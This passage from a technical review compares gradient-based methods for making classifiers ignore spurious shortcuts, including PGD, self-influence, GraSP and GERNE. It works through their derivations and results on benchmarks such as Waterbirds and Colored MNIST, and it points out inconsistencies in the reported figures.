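Pastore and colleagues also tested their method with the true groups in place of the estimated ones. On Corrupted CIFAR10, this raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% at ρ = 95%, and from 27.3% to 36.0% at ρ = 99.5%.

### Blurring the images after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains an ordinary network to completion and then looks for the samples it has memorised. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes, because a rule shared by thousands of images should survive a small disturbance better than a solution tailored to one image. The method doesn't require choosing a stopping time or a score threshold, but it does require choosing the strength of the blur.

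On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the conflicting images, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because aligned images far outnumber conflicting ones, only 169 of the 462 images flagged this way were conflicting, a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

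Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to an aligned image does little harm. The results for the two conflicting groups cast some doubt on this:

| Conflicting group | Precision of flags within the class | ERM | Flagged groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 51% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 34% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |

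Recall was almost identical for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but the flags achieved 82% of the possible gain for the waterbirds and only 27% for the landbirds, where precision was lower. Precision may not explain the whole gap, because the sampling also balances the classes, which favours the rarer waterbirds. Kumar tested one dataset with a single random seed.

The blur may also work because it removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the colour and coarse structure of the background. A network that uses both would then rely more on the background, which would change its answer mainly on conflicting images, whether or not it has memorised them. If so, the test could fail when the shortcut is a fine detail. For example, the shortcut in the second Corrupted CIFAR10 set is often a type of image noise, so blurring might remove it and leave the object recognisable.

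## What does the norm of the parameter gradient add?

The score 1 − p measures only how wrong a biased network is about a sample. Per-sample Gradient-based Debiasing (PGD), the method of Ahn and colleagues, instead uses the norm of the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the network's parameters. This norm also depends on the features the network computes from the image. PGD uses it to set how often each image appears in later training, without dividing the samples into two groups.

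### PGD in three steps

1. Train a biased network on random batches with generalized cross-entropy, which favours easy samples.
2. For each training image, compute the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy on the final layer's weights and take its L2 norm. Divide by the sum of all the norms to get the image's chance of selection.
3. Continue training the same network with cross-entropy, drawing batches according to these chances.

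Both training stages use augmentation (random rotations, crops and colour changes) on all the image benchmarks except CelebA. Without it, the network would train repeatedly on the same few hundred conflicting images.

PGD calculates its sampling probabilities once, whereas gradient alignment recalculates its weights at every step. Ahn and colleagues tried updating the probabilities every epoch on Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%. Accuracy fell from 96.88% to 92.19%, and training took almost three hours instead of 34 minutes. They attribute the lower accuracy to the constantly changing training distribution. But the norms still came from the biased network, so the experiment did not test gradient alignment's approach of computing weights from the network being corrected.

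Fixed sampling probabilities could lose their effect once the network memorises the oversampled images, as fixed loss weights do, though augmentation probably delays this. Using the norms as loss weights instead of sampling probabilities lowered accuracy to 94.70% at ρ = 99.5%, but made almost no difference at 99% or 95%.

### A product of two lengths

The final layer multiplies a list of features $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get the logits. Let $e$ be the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Raising the weight from feature $k$ to class $c$ changes that class's logit at the rate $h_k$, so

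$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ck}} = e_c\, h_k$$

The L2 norm squares these entries, adds them up and takes the root. The double sum separates into two factors:

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}\Big\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_c \sum_k e_c^2\, h_k^2} = \|e\|_2\, \|h\|_2$$

PGD's score is therefore the length of the error vector times the length of the feature vector. With ten classes, the length of the error vector is always between 1.05 and 1.41 times (1 − p), so it adds little information beyond the output probability. Only the length of the feature vector is substantially new information.

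The length of the feature vector is unlikely to change which group has the higher scores. If the biased network has p = 0.99 on a red zero and p = 0.02 on a green one, 1 − p is 98 times as large for the green zero, and the red zero's feature vector would have to be about 98 times as long to cancel the difference. Among the green zeros, 1 − p is nearly constant, so feature length mostly determines which of them appear more often in training.

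Ahn and colleagues also tried the L1 norm and the largest absolute entry of the gradient. The L1 norm factors into (2 − 2p) times the L1 norm of the features, which is exactly the gradient contribution multiplied by feature size. The largest absolute entry factors into (1 − p) times the largest absolute feature. All three norms worked well, so how the network spreads probability among the wrong classes seems to matter little. Squaring the L2 norm gave lower accuracy.

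### Is the gradient "much more informative"?

Ahn and colleagues argue that gradients are much more informative than logits or features because they have more dimensions. In their Colored MNIST network, the final layer has 64 features and ten classes, so its weight gradient has 640 entries. But 74 numbers, the 64 features and ten errors, determine all 640 entries, and PGD reduces those entries to a single norm.

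Part of their case comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) used a gradient norm to detect such inputs. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the average share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepted was up to 16.33 percentage points lower than with the previous best method. This gradient is computed from the gap between the network's prediction and a uniform guess, without using a label, and is larger for familiar inputs. PGD relies on the opposite pattern, in which unusual samples have larger gradients.

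Results from other work on the same task are mixed. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) reports larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs, though the separation is clearer in some layers than others. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) finds that last-layer gradients are more informative than those of the whole network. This supports PGD's simplification of using only the last layer, but also suggests that the many other parameters add little.

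Two experiments on Colored MNIST are more directly relevant to PGD. When Ahn and colleagues sampled in proportion to loss instead of gradient norm, accuracy at ρ = 99.5% fell from 96.88% to 30.63%, far below ERM. Replacing the loss with the gradient norm in Learning from Failure raised accuracy only from 91.35% to 93.29%.

The first result does not isolate the effect of the features. Loss and 1 − p rank samples identically, but loss has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified samples can make up much of what is drawn. Sampling in proportion to 1 − p would have shown what the feature length adds, but the paper does not include that comparison.

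Comparing rankings avoids this problem. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) ranked training samples by loss, by gradient norm and by two influence scores. For each ranking, they took as many top-ranked samples as there were conflicting ones and measured precision. Across the four rankings, precision was between about 17% and 20% on Waterbirds and between 6% and 11% on BFFHQ, the face dataset. It varied more on Corrupted CIFAR10 (13% to 23%) and Colored MNIST (27% to 42%). So on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, which have more natural images, ranking by gradient norm instead of loss changed precision by at most a few points.

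### The Fisher-information argument

Ahn and colleagues also justify PGD with Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. It is the average over samples of the outer product of each sample's log-probability gradient with itself. When the number of samples $n$ is large, the matrix's inverse, divided by $n$, approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated parameters.

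Their first theorem bounds the expected test loss of an ERM model:

$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2n}\, \mathrm{Tr}\big[I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big]\; \mathrm{Tr}\big[I_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since no one can choose the test data in advance, they try to make the first trace small by changing how often each training sample appears. They cannot solve this problem for a whole network, so they solve it for a model with one parameter and two groups of samples.

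Suppose 95 aligned samples each have the loss ½(θ + a)², and 5 conflicting samples each have the loss ½(θ − a)². The aligned samples pull θ towards −a and the conflicting ones towards a. ERM settles where the gradients add up to zero:

$$95(\theta + a) + 5(\theta - a) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = -0.9a$$

At that point, each aligned sample has a gradient of size 0.1a and each conflicting sample has one of size 1.9a. The gradient sizes sum to 9.5a in both groups (95 × 0.1a and 5 × 1.9a), so sampling in proportion to gradient size gives each group half the total sampling probability. Each aligned sample then has a 0.53% chance of selection and each conflicting sample a 10% chance. Retraining with these probabilities moves θ to 0, halfway between the groups, and raises the average squared gradient from 0.19a² to a². Its inverse, which the method aims to minimise, falls from 5.3/a² to 1/a².

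The exact balance depends on every sample in a group having the same gradient. In a real network, gradients within a group can partly cancel, so the two groups' total norms need not match at an ERM solution.

An even split also leaves some correlation when there are ten digits and ten colours, because colour and digit are unrelated only when 90% of images are conflicting. Generalized cross-entropy shifts the split further towards conflicting images. At ρ = 99.5%, a network that uses only colour would minimize this loss by giving the aligned digit all but about a ten-billionth of the probability. Aligned images would then have almost no chance of selection. Real training stops well before this point, but the effect may partly explain why the biased loss helps PGD.

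A more serious problem is that two of the general theorem's assumptions contradict each other. One requires a true model that gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. The paper then shows that the log-probability gradient at this model is zero, so the model's Fisher information is also zero. But another assumption requires the Fisher information to be invertible for every model, including this one.

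The practical objective is also a poor guide for networks that can memorise their training data. As such a network comes to fit every sample, all the gradients approach zero and the inverse grows without limit, even if the network has learned shape. This cannot happen in the one-parameter example, where no value of θ fits both groups. Ahn and colleagues found that PGD lowered the trace on two datasets, but this does not show that the lower trace caused the higher accuracy.

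### How much PGD improves accuracy

The table gives unbiased accuracy for the image datasets with a stated ρ and worst-group accuracy for the last two rows.

| Dataset | ρ | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 60.94 | 91.35 | 85.84 | 96.88 |
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 95.12 | 98.18 | 96.56 | 98.62 |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 90% for each shortcut | 25.23 | 19.18 | 25.34 | 61.38 |
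| Multi-bias MNIST | 70% for each shortcut | 87.61 | 89.89 | 85.44 | 90.76 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 99.5% | 23.06 | 28.83 | 25.34 | 30.15 |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 77.77 | 82.13 | 77.93 | 84.20 |
| CelebA, worst group | – | 47.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 88.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | – | 58.6 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 70.6 |

Multi-bias MNIST places a digit beside a letter, a piece of clothing and a Japanese character, each with its own colour. The task is to name the digit, and the other seven attributes are shortcuts. When each shortcut is aligned with the digit in 90% of images, 52% of images conflict with at least one shortcut. A method that only divides images into aligned and conflicting groups would treat an image with one conflict the same as an image with five. PGD can give them different chances of being sampled, which may be why its lead is so large on this dataset.

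In CivilComments, a model must label online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. PGD beats Just Train Twice by 1.3 points, but the baseline figures for this dataset and CelebA come from an earlier paper. The reported average accuracy on CelebA is 88.6%, lower than the worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, which is impossible for the same model. With a smaller network, PGD reached 82.73% in the worst group and 89.27% on average.

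An ablation separates the contributions of the biased loss and augmentation:

| Version of PGD | Colored MNIST, ρ = 99.5% | Multi-bias MNIST, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.93 | 40.58 |
| Biased loss only | 93.18 | 45.70 |
| Augmentation only | 91.19 | 46.70 |
| Both | 96.88 | 61.38 |

Ahn and colleagues gave the baselines the same augmentation, so the fairest test of gradient-based sampling alone is to compare ERM with the third row. The third row is 30 points higher on Colored MNIST and 21 points higher on Multi-bias MNIST. The biased loss then adds about 6 and 15 points, respectively. The benefit of augmentation may not carry over to other shortcuts, because random colour changes weaken the colour cue itself.

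PGD does little harm when there is no shortcut to correct. On Colored MNIST with colour unrelated to the digit, it scored 98.43%, compared with 99.04% for ERM. On ordinary CIFAR10 it did slightly better than ERM.

### Self-influence

Self-influence estimates how much a sample's own loss would rise if the sample were missing from the training set. Its usual approximation is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

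where $z$ is the sample and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If $H$ were the identity matrix, this would be the squared gradient norm. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, where the rest of the data constrains the parameters least. For example, with a gradient of (1, 1) and curvatures of 10 and 0.1 along the two axes, self-influence is 0.1 + 10 = 10.1. Nearly all of it comes from the flat direction.

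Researchers often use self-influence to find wrong labels. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", the network can learn that label only from the photograph itself, so removing it from training sharply raises the network's loss on it. Jung and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conflicting samples, which also contradict the pattern the network has learned.

They point out a limit to the analogy. A seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls, so a network that has begun to recognize the birds can classify it without having trained on it. Self-influence therefore works best before the network learns the intrinsic feature. They compute it after five epochs of training with generalized cross-entropy, using only the last layer, and call the result bias-conditioned self-influence.

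They compared it with self-influence from ordinary training. According to the paper's appendix, both networks trained for five epochs, so the difference comes from the loss. The figures are again precision among the top-ranked samples, where the number of top-ranked samples equals the number of conflicting samples.

| Dataset | ρ | Ordinary loss | Biased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 31.9 | 92.1 |
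| Colored MNIST | 98% | 39.4 | 82.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 99.5% | 63.3 | 38.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 98% | 20.2 | 50.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | 95% | 42.2 | 60.5 |

The biased loss usually helps, but it clearly hurts on Corrupted CIFAR10 at ρ = 99.5%. To improve precision further, Jung and colleagues train three networks separately, take the 100 highest-scoring samples in each class from each network, and keep only the samples that all three select. On Corrupted CIFAR10 at ρ = 99%, this raised precision from 25% to 68% and reduced the set from 1,000 images to about 267.

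They then fine-tune a trained model for 100 steps, using this small set and a lightly weighted sample of the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.7% to 87.6% for an ERM model. On CivilComments, it rose from 63.7% to 78.5% for a model trained with Just Train Twice, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.9%. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, an ERM model gained only 4.1 points, reaching 75.9%.

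The curvature term does not seem to be essential. Jung and colleagues also tried TracIn, which estimates a sample's self-influence by summing its squared gradient norms at checkpoints during training, without a Hessian. Combined with another debiasing method, TracIn reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on BFFHQ, compared with 89.7% and 65.8% for the version with curvature. A plain gradient norm can therefore work about as well, provided it comes from a network at the right stage of training.

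### Conflicting, difficult or mislabelled?

In a network that relies on colour, a badly written zero or a red zero labelled "seven" can have as large a gradient as a green zero, although the mislabelled example should get less emphasis. PGD's method and theory both assume that all labels are correct, and Ahn and colleagues leave corrupted data to future work.

With even moderate label noise, mislabelled samples can far outnumber conflicting ones. Replacing 10% of the labels in a set of 54,000 Colored MNIST images at ρ = 99% with random digits leaves about 4,860 images with wrong labels, since one replacement in ten happens to be correct. Only about 490 images are both conflicting and correctly labelled. If both kinds have similar gradient norms, PGD draws about ten mislabelled images for every correctly labelled conflicting one.

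Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested several correction methods on such data:

| Method | ρ = 99%, 10% of labels redrawn | ρ = 95%, 50% of labels redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2 | 77.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy alone | 19.5 | 73.5 |
| Entropy-based method | 91.8 | 94.6 |

Learning from Failure did worse than ERM at both noise levels. Just Train Twice still helped on Colored MNIST but did worse than ERM on Corrupted CIFAR10. The tests did not include PGD. Its error vector uses the given label, so the same confusion should affect it, but no one has directly measured how badly.

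Removing suspicious labels first does not solve the problem, because several noise-cleaning methods that Ahn and Yun tried removed nearly all the wrong labels but also discarded valuable conflicting samples. When they gave the conflicting samples 50 times the normal weight, the methods could remove the noise without discarding those samples. This experiment used the true groups, so it shows only that conflicting samples should be upweighted before the labels are cleaned.

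Their own method uses a score that does not depend on the label. It trains a biased network mainly on low-loss samples, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled. It then measures the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. If the network gives "zero" 99% for a red zero, the entropy is about 0.08, whatever the label. If it splits its probability equally between two digits for a green zero, the entropy is 0.69. The final network trains on samples drawn in proportion to entropy, with a loss that resists label noise.

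Entropy would not identify a green zero if the network predicted from colour with complete confidence, because a confident prediction has low entropy even when it is wrong. The method therefore needs a biased network that is still uncertain when colour and shape disagree. The method's gain over ERM on Corrupted CIFAR10 at ρ = 99% was only 0.6 points.

The final-layer gradient contains some information that could separate the two kinds of sample. Changing a label changes the error vector but not the feature vector, so a red zero has the same features whether or not it is mislabelled. A green zero has different features because its colour is different. The norm keeps the feature vector's length but discards its direction, where most of that difference may lie.

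## Does a gradient's direction separate the groups better than its size?

The norm of a sample's gradient measures how strongly the sample affects the network's weight update, but not the direction of that effect. Several methods also use the direction, either to identify samples that conflict with the shortcut or to decide how to weight the groups.

### Same length, different direction

The colour-and-shape model illustrates how the norm discards a gradient's direction. The model predicts "zero" when its output, $4w_c c + w_s s$, is positive and "one" when it is negative. Here $c$ is +1 for red images and −1 for green images, and $s$ is +1 for the shape of a zero and −1 for the shape of a one.

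With both weights at zero, every image has p = 50%. A red zero pushes the colour weight up by 2 and the shape weight up by 0.5. A green zero pushes the colour weight down by 2 and the shape weight up by 0.5. Both gradients have length 2.06, but their cosine similarity is −0.88 because the first strengthens the shortcut and the second weakens it.

Once the model has learned colour, size does separate these two images, but it creates a different confusion:

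| Image | Push on colour weight | Push on shape weight | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.04 |
| Green zero | −3.93 | +0.98 | 4.05 |
| Red zero labelled "one" | −3.96 | −0.99 | 4.08 |

The green zero and the mislabelled red zero have almost the same gradient length, so only the direction shows that the first strengthens shape and the second weakens it.

### Gradient Space Partitioning

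Methods that help minority groups usually give more weight to high-loss samples, while methods that protect against bad data discard them. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to resolve this conflict by clustering gradients. Their method, Gradient Space Partitioning (GraSP), has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary ERM classifier.
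2. Compute the gradient $f_i$ of each training sample's loss with respect to the parameters.
3. Within each class, subtract the mean gradient μ and compute the cosine distance between every pair of samples.
4. Cluster the samples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as groups and isolated points as outliers.

The distance in step 3 is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\langle f_i - \mu,\; f_j - \mu\rangle}{\|f_i-\mu\|\,\|f_j-\mu\|}$$

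GraSP then discards the outliers and trains a final model with Group DRO on the inferred groups. DBSCAN does not require the number of groups in advance, but it does require a radius and the minimum number of neighbours a sample must have within that radius to count as part of a dense region. Zeng and colleagues choose both settings without group labels, using a standard measure of how compact the clusters are.

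Their argument for clustering gradients instead of features uses logistic regression. If $x$ is a sample's feature vector, $y$ its label (0 or 1) and $q$ the predicted probability of class 1, the gradient is

$$f = (q - y)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The gradient is the feature vector, with a 1 added for the bias term, multiplied by the error. Correctly classified samples have errors near zero, so they move towards the origin, while misclassified samples stay roughly where they were. This helps when the majority group consists of several separate clusters, one of which lies close to the minority, because the majority clusters collapse into one in gradient space.

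Moving from feature space to gradient space also shifts the mean. In feature space, the mean lies among the majority samples, so after centring they point in all directions. In gradient space, the few samples with large errors pull the mean towards them, so it lies between the two groups and each group points in a different direction after centring.

The formula also shows that the advantage over features comes from the gradient's size. Within one class, $q - y$ has the same sign for every example, so multiplying by it changes the vectors' lengths but not the angles between them. Without centring, the cosine distances between gradients would equal those between the feature vectors with the added 1. The error affects the clustering only by changing the mean that centring subtracts. For a logistic regression, GraSP therefore combines the direction of the features with the size of the error.

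### How well does GraSP recover the groups?

Zeng and colleagues tested GraSP on a synthetic dataset, Waterbirds, COMPAS and CivilComments. The synthetic dataset has 1,000 points in two dimensions, and a damaged version has 5% of its labels flipped. For Waterbirds, they computed gradients from a logistic regression on the features of a pretrained network. Their damaged version of Waterbirds has wrong labels on 2% of the images and blurs or distorts another 3%. COMPAS contains 7,214 criminal-justice records, grouped by race and sex, and the task is to predict reoffending.

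The scores below are adjusted Rand indices, which are 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping. EIIL and George are earlier methods for inferring groups. The fourth column gives scores for GraSP's clustering method applied to features instead of gradients.

| Dataset | EIIL | George | Feature clustering | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
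| Synthetic, damaged | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds, damaged | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

GraSP has the best score in every row, but its lead over features on Waterbirds is partly due to DBSCAN clustering the features poorly. With K-means, a simpler clustering method, features score 0.39 and gradients 0.72.

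Better group recovery did not reliably lead to better classifiers. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after training with Group DRO on each set of inferred groups:

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | George | GraSP | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 66.7 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 60.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, damaged | 52.5 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 85.5 |
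| COMPAS | 47.1 | 5.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 46.3 |
| CivilComments | 46.6 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 69.4 |

On clean Waterbirds, GraSP did slightly worse than EIIL, whose groups were barely better than random. The gain on the synthetic data may amount to two test points, because all the scores in that row are multiples of one fifteenth. GraSP's best result is on CivilComments, but its figures there match its figures on damaged Waterbirds to two decimal places. George's figures do too, which suggests a copying error. GraSP's recovery scores for clean and damaged Waterbirds also match to four decimal places, which is surprising because 5% of the images were changed. The evidence that GraSP withstands bad data is therefore weaker than it appears in the tables.

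### Comparing the full gradient with its norm

Zeng and colleagues did not test clustering against a simple ranking by gradient norm. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the norm with an isolation forest, an outlier detector, applied to the whole gradient vector. They used each method to remove the 5% of training samples with the most unusual gradients from a set containing mislabelled images, and then retrained.

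On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the norms found wrong labels slightly more accurately (98% against 96%), but retraining after using the full vector gave much better test accuracy (96% against 87%). On real photographs with human labelling errors, the advantage disappeared:

| Dataset | No removal | L1 norm | L2 norm | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 90.87 | 91.86 | 92.21 | 91.36 |
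| CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | 89.17 | 90.66 | 90.25 | 90.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 82.27 | 84.20 | 82.99 | 83.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.36 | 60.32 | 61.40 | 60.99 |

One of the two norms was best in every row. This experiment concerns wrong labels rather than shortcuts, and its task is only to find unusual samples. Direction should help most in telling conflicting samples from mislabelled ones, as in the colour-and-shape example.

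Features alone may also be enough to find the groups. *Let Samples Speak* separates minority samples by their position relative to the average feature vector of their class, without using gradients. But clusters found in any single set of features may reflect noise or ordinary variation, such as different bird species, and clusters of gradients could have the same problem. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* therefore proposes candidate groupings from several representations of the same images and tests each grouping in the features of the model it aims to correct.

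### Weighting known groups by agreement

When the groups are known, direction can help decide how much weight each one gets. Group DRO sets the weights by loss, so it can end up concentrating on a group with many wrong labels. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, instead favour groups whose gradients also reduce the loss of other groups. Their Common Gradient Descent multiplies the weight of group $i$ at each step by

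$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i\, \ell_j}\; \cos(g_i, g_j)\Big)$$

and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Here $\ell_i$ is the group's average loss, $g_i$ its gradient, and η controls how fast the weights change. If the gradients of different groups are perpendicular, only the term with $j = i$ remains and the rule reduces to that of Group DRO. The loss replaces the gradient norm in the formula because the norms vary so widely that they make the weights unstable.

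In a small test with three groups, Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in one group. Group DRO trained almost entirely on that group, while Common Gradient Descent did not and had a lower worst-group test loss (0.25 against 0.35). Common Gradient Descent also had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.9% against 85.0%) and CelebA (90.0% against 86.1%), but it did slightly worse on two text datasets.

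This is fairly good evidence that a gradient's direction separates the groups better than its size, since both methods had the same group labels and similar tuning. The advantage over simple fixed weights was smaller on Waterbirds, where the fixed weights reached 86.9%.

### GERNE: extrapolating between two gradients

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, use the difference between two gradients to steer training. At each step, their method, GERNE, draws two batches with equal numbers from each class. The biased batch has the same mix of aligned and conflicting samples as the training set, and the less biased batch has a more even mix. GERNE then updates the network with

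$$g_{\text{ext}} = g_{\text{less}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{less}} - g_{\text{biased}})$$

where β is the extrapolation factor. The update starts from the less biased gradient and continues in the direction that leads away from the biased one.

This looks like a use of direction, but on average it is a form of reweighting. Let $g_A$ and $g_C$ be the average gradients of aligned and conflicting samples. With conflicting shares of 5% and 20% in the two batches,

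$$g_{\text{biased}} = 0.95\, g_A + 0.05\, g_C, \qquad g_{\text{less}} = 0.80\, g_A + 0.20\, g_C$$

With β = 2, the coefficient of $g_C$ is 0.20 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.50, and the coefficient of $g_A$ is 0.80 + 2 × (0.80 − 0.95) = 0.50. On average, the update is the same as one from a batch in which half the examples are conflicting. The calculation does not use the angle between $g_A$ and $g_C$.

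For any number of shortcut values $A$, such as ten colours, Asaad and colleagues give the effective share of samples with value $a$ in a class as

$$\alpha + c\,(\beta+1)\Big(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha\Big)$$

where α is that value's share in the training data and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how balanced the second batch is. At β = −1 the method is class-balanced ERM. With $c(\beta+1) = 1$ it matches resampling to equal groups, and beyond that the rare groups get more than an equal share.

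Every effective share must stay between 0 and 1, which limits β. In the example, the conflicting share is 0.20 + 0.15β, so β must lie between −1.33 and 5.33. Above the upper limit, aligned samples have a negative weight and training raises their loss. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5% with $c$ = 0.5, the upper limit is 1.22. Training was less stable at β = 1.2 and diverged above the limit.

GERNE differs from ordinary reweighting in the noise of its two-batch estimate. Asaad and colleagues calculate that this noise persists after the network has memorised the conflicting samples, and suggest that it helps the network avoid solutions that generalise poorly. They support this with a variance calculation but did not train an equivalent single-batch method for comparison. β stays fixed throughout training, unlike the weights in gradient alignment, and they leave adjusting it to future work.

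### GERNE without bias labels

If the shortcut is unknown, GERNE first trains a biased network. It then treats the fraction $t$ of samples with the lowest p in each class as the conflicting group and runs the algorithm as before. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, the strictest cutoff selected about 28 of the 55,000 images, all of them conflicting, and GERNE still reached roughly 70% accuracy, compared with 35.2% for ERM.

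Extrapolation has a theoretical advantage when the groups are impure. Suppose 40% of the presumed conflicting group and 1% of the other group really conflict with the shortcut. No mixture of the two groups can have more than 40% conflicting samples, but extrapolating with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 gives an effective share of 1.2 × 40% − 0.2 × 1% = 47.8%. This works only if aligned samples in the two groups have similar gradients, which they may not, because the biased network separated them by how easy they are.

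### What extrapolation adds to accuracy

Asaad and colleagues compared GERNE with resampling the groups to equal size, using true group labels for both. GERNE's extrapolation added 0.1 to 0.8 points of unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR10. On BFFHQ, the face dataset, it added 7.3 points (77.1% against 69.8%), but that score counts only conflicting test images. Giving conflicting samples extra weight could raise this score while lowering accuracy on aligned images.

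Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which labels are available:

| Group labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Training and validation | GERNE | 90.2 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| Validation only | ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Validation only | GERNE | 90.2 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
| None | ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
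| None | GERNE | 89.9 | 74.2 | 63.1 |

Without any group labels, GERNE does no better than ERM on CivilComments and scores 12 points lower on CelebA than it does with validation labels. GERNE's score on Waterbirds hardly changes, but that dataset's validation set has equal numbers of both backgrounds in each class, which makes choosing settings easier than it would be in practice. Idrissi and colleagues had also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

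The best group shares may not be equal, or even on the straight line from the original shares to equal ones. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds that a range of unequal shares can also give robust performance. It uses gradients to derive directions for changing the shares, and these can diverge from that line. GERNE can move past equal shares, but only along the same line.

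### Tumour images

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, November 2025), from the same group, applied GERNE to microscope images of tumours. It divided large images into patches and labelled a patch as tumour if at least one pixel showed tumour tissue. Tumour patches tended to contain a lot of tissue, while most others were nearly empty. An ERM network made more errors on patches that broke this pattern, including tumour patches with little tissue, which often lie at a tumour's edge.

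They split the patches into "small tissue" and "large tissue" at two different cutoffs:

| Method | How they chose the model | Worst group, 10% cutoff | Class average, 10% cutoff | Worst group, 3% cutoff | Class average, 3% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class average | 63.8 | 93.5 | 48.9 | 93.5 |
| ERM | Worst group | 73.5 | 92.3 | 69.5 | 92.9 |
| GERNE | Worst group | 80.9 | 90.9 | 76.4 | 88.6 |

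GERNE improved worst-group accuracy by about 7 points over an ERM model chosen the same way, but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 and 4.3 points. Choosing the ERM model by worst-group accuracy had a larger effect, of 10 and 21 points. Tissue size is also a less clear-cut shortcut than colour, because a patch with almost no tissue has little room for a tumour.

### One gradient step on a frozen model

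*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, published in May 2026, uses gradients to find the shortcut inside a trained model without changing its weights. For the class "waterbird", the method works as follows:

1. Cut the images that the model calls waterbirds into patches and factor their internal activations into ten recurring patterns, or concepts.
2. Collect the model's mistakes on held-out images. False negatives are waterbirds it called landbirds, and false positives are landbirds it called waterbirds.
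3. For each mistake, change the activations by one gradient step towards the correct answer.
4. Record which concepts appear and which disappear.

A waterbird that the model missed already has a waterbird's features, so a correction is more likely to add a missing background. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably has water behind it, so the correction removes water. The bias score averages the net rate of additions among false negatives and the net rate of removals among false positives. If the correction adds the "sea" concept to 70% of false negatives and removes it from 60% of false positives, the score is 0.65. The method flags concepts with scores above 0.55.

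The gradient's direction contributes less here than it might seem. With two classes and a linear last layer, the step on these activations is

$$a' = a + d\,(1-p)\,(w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$
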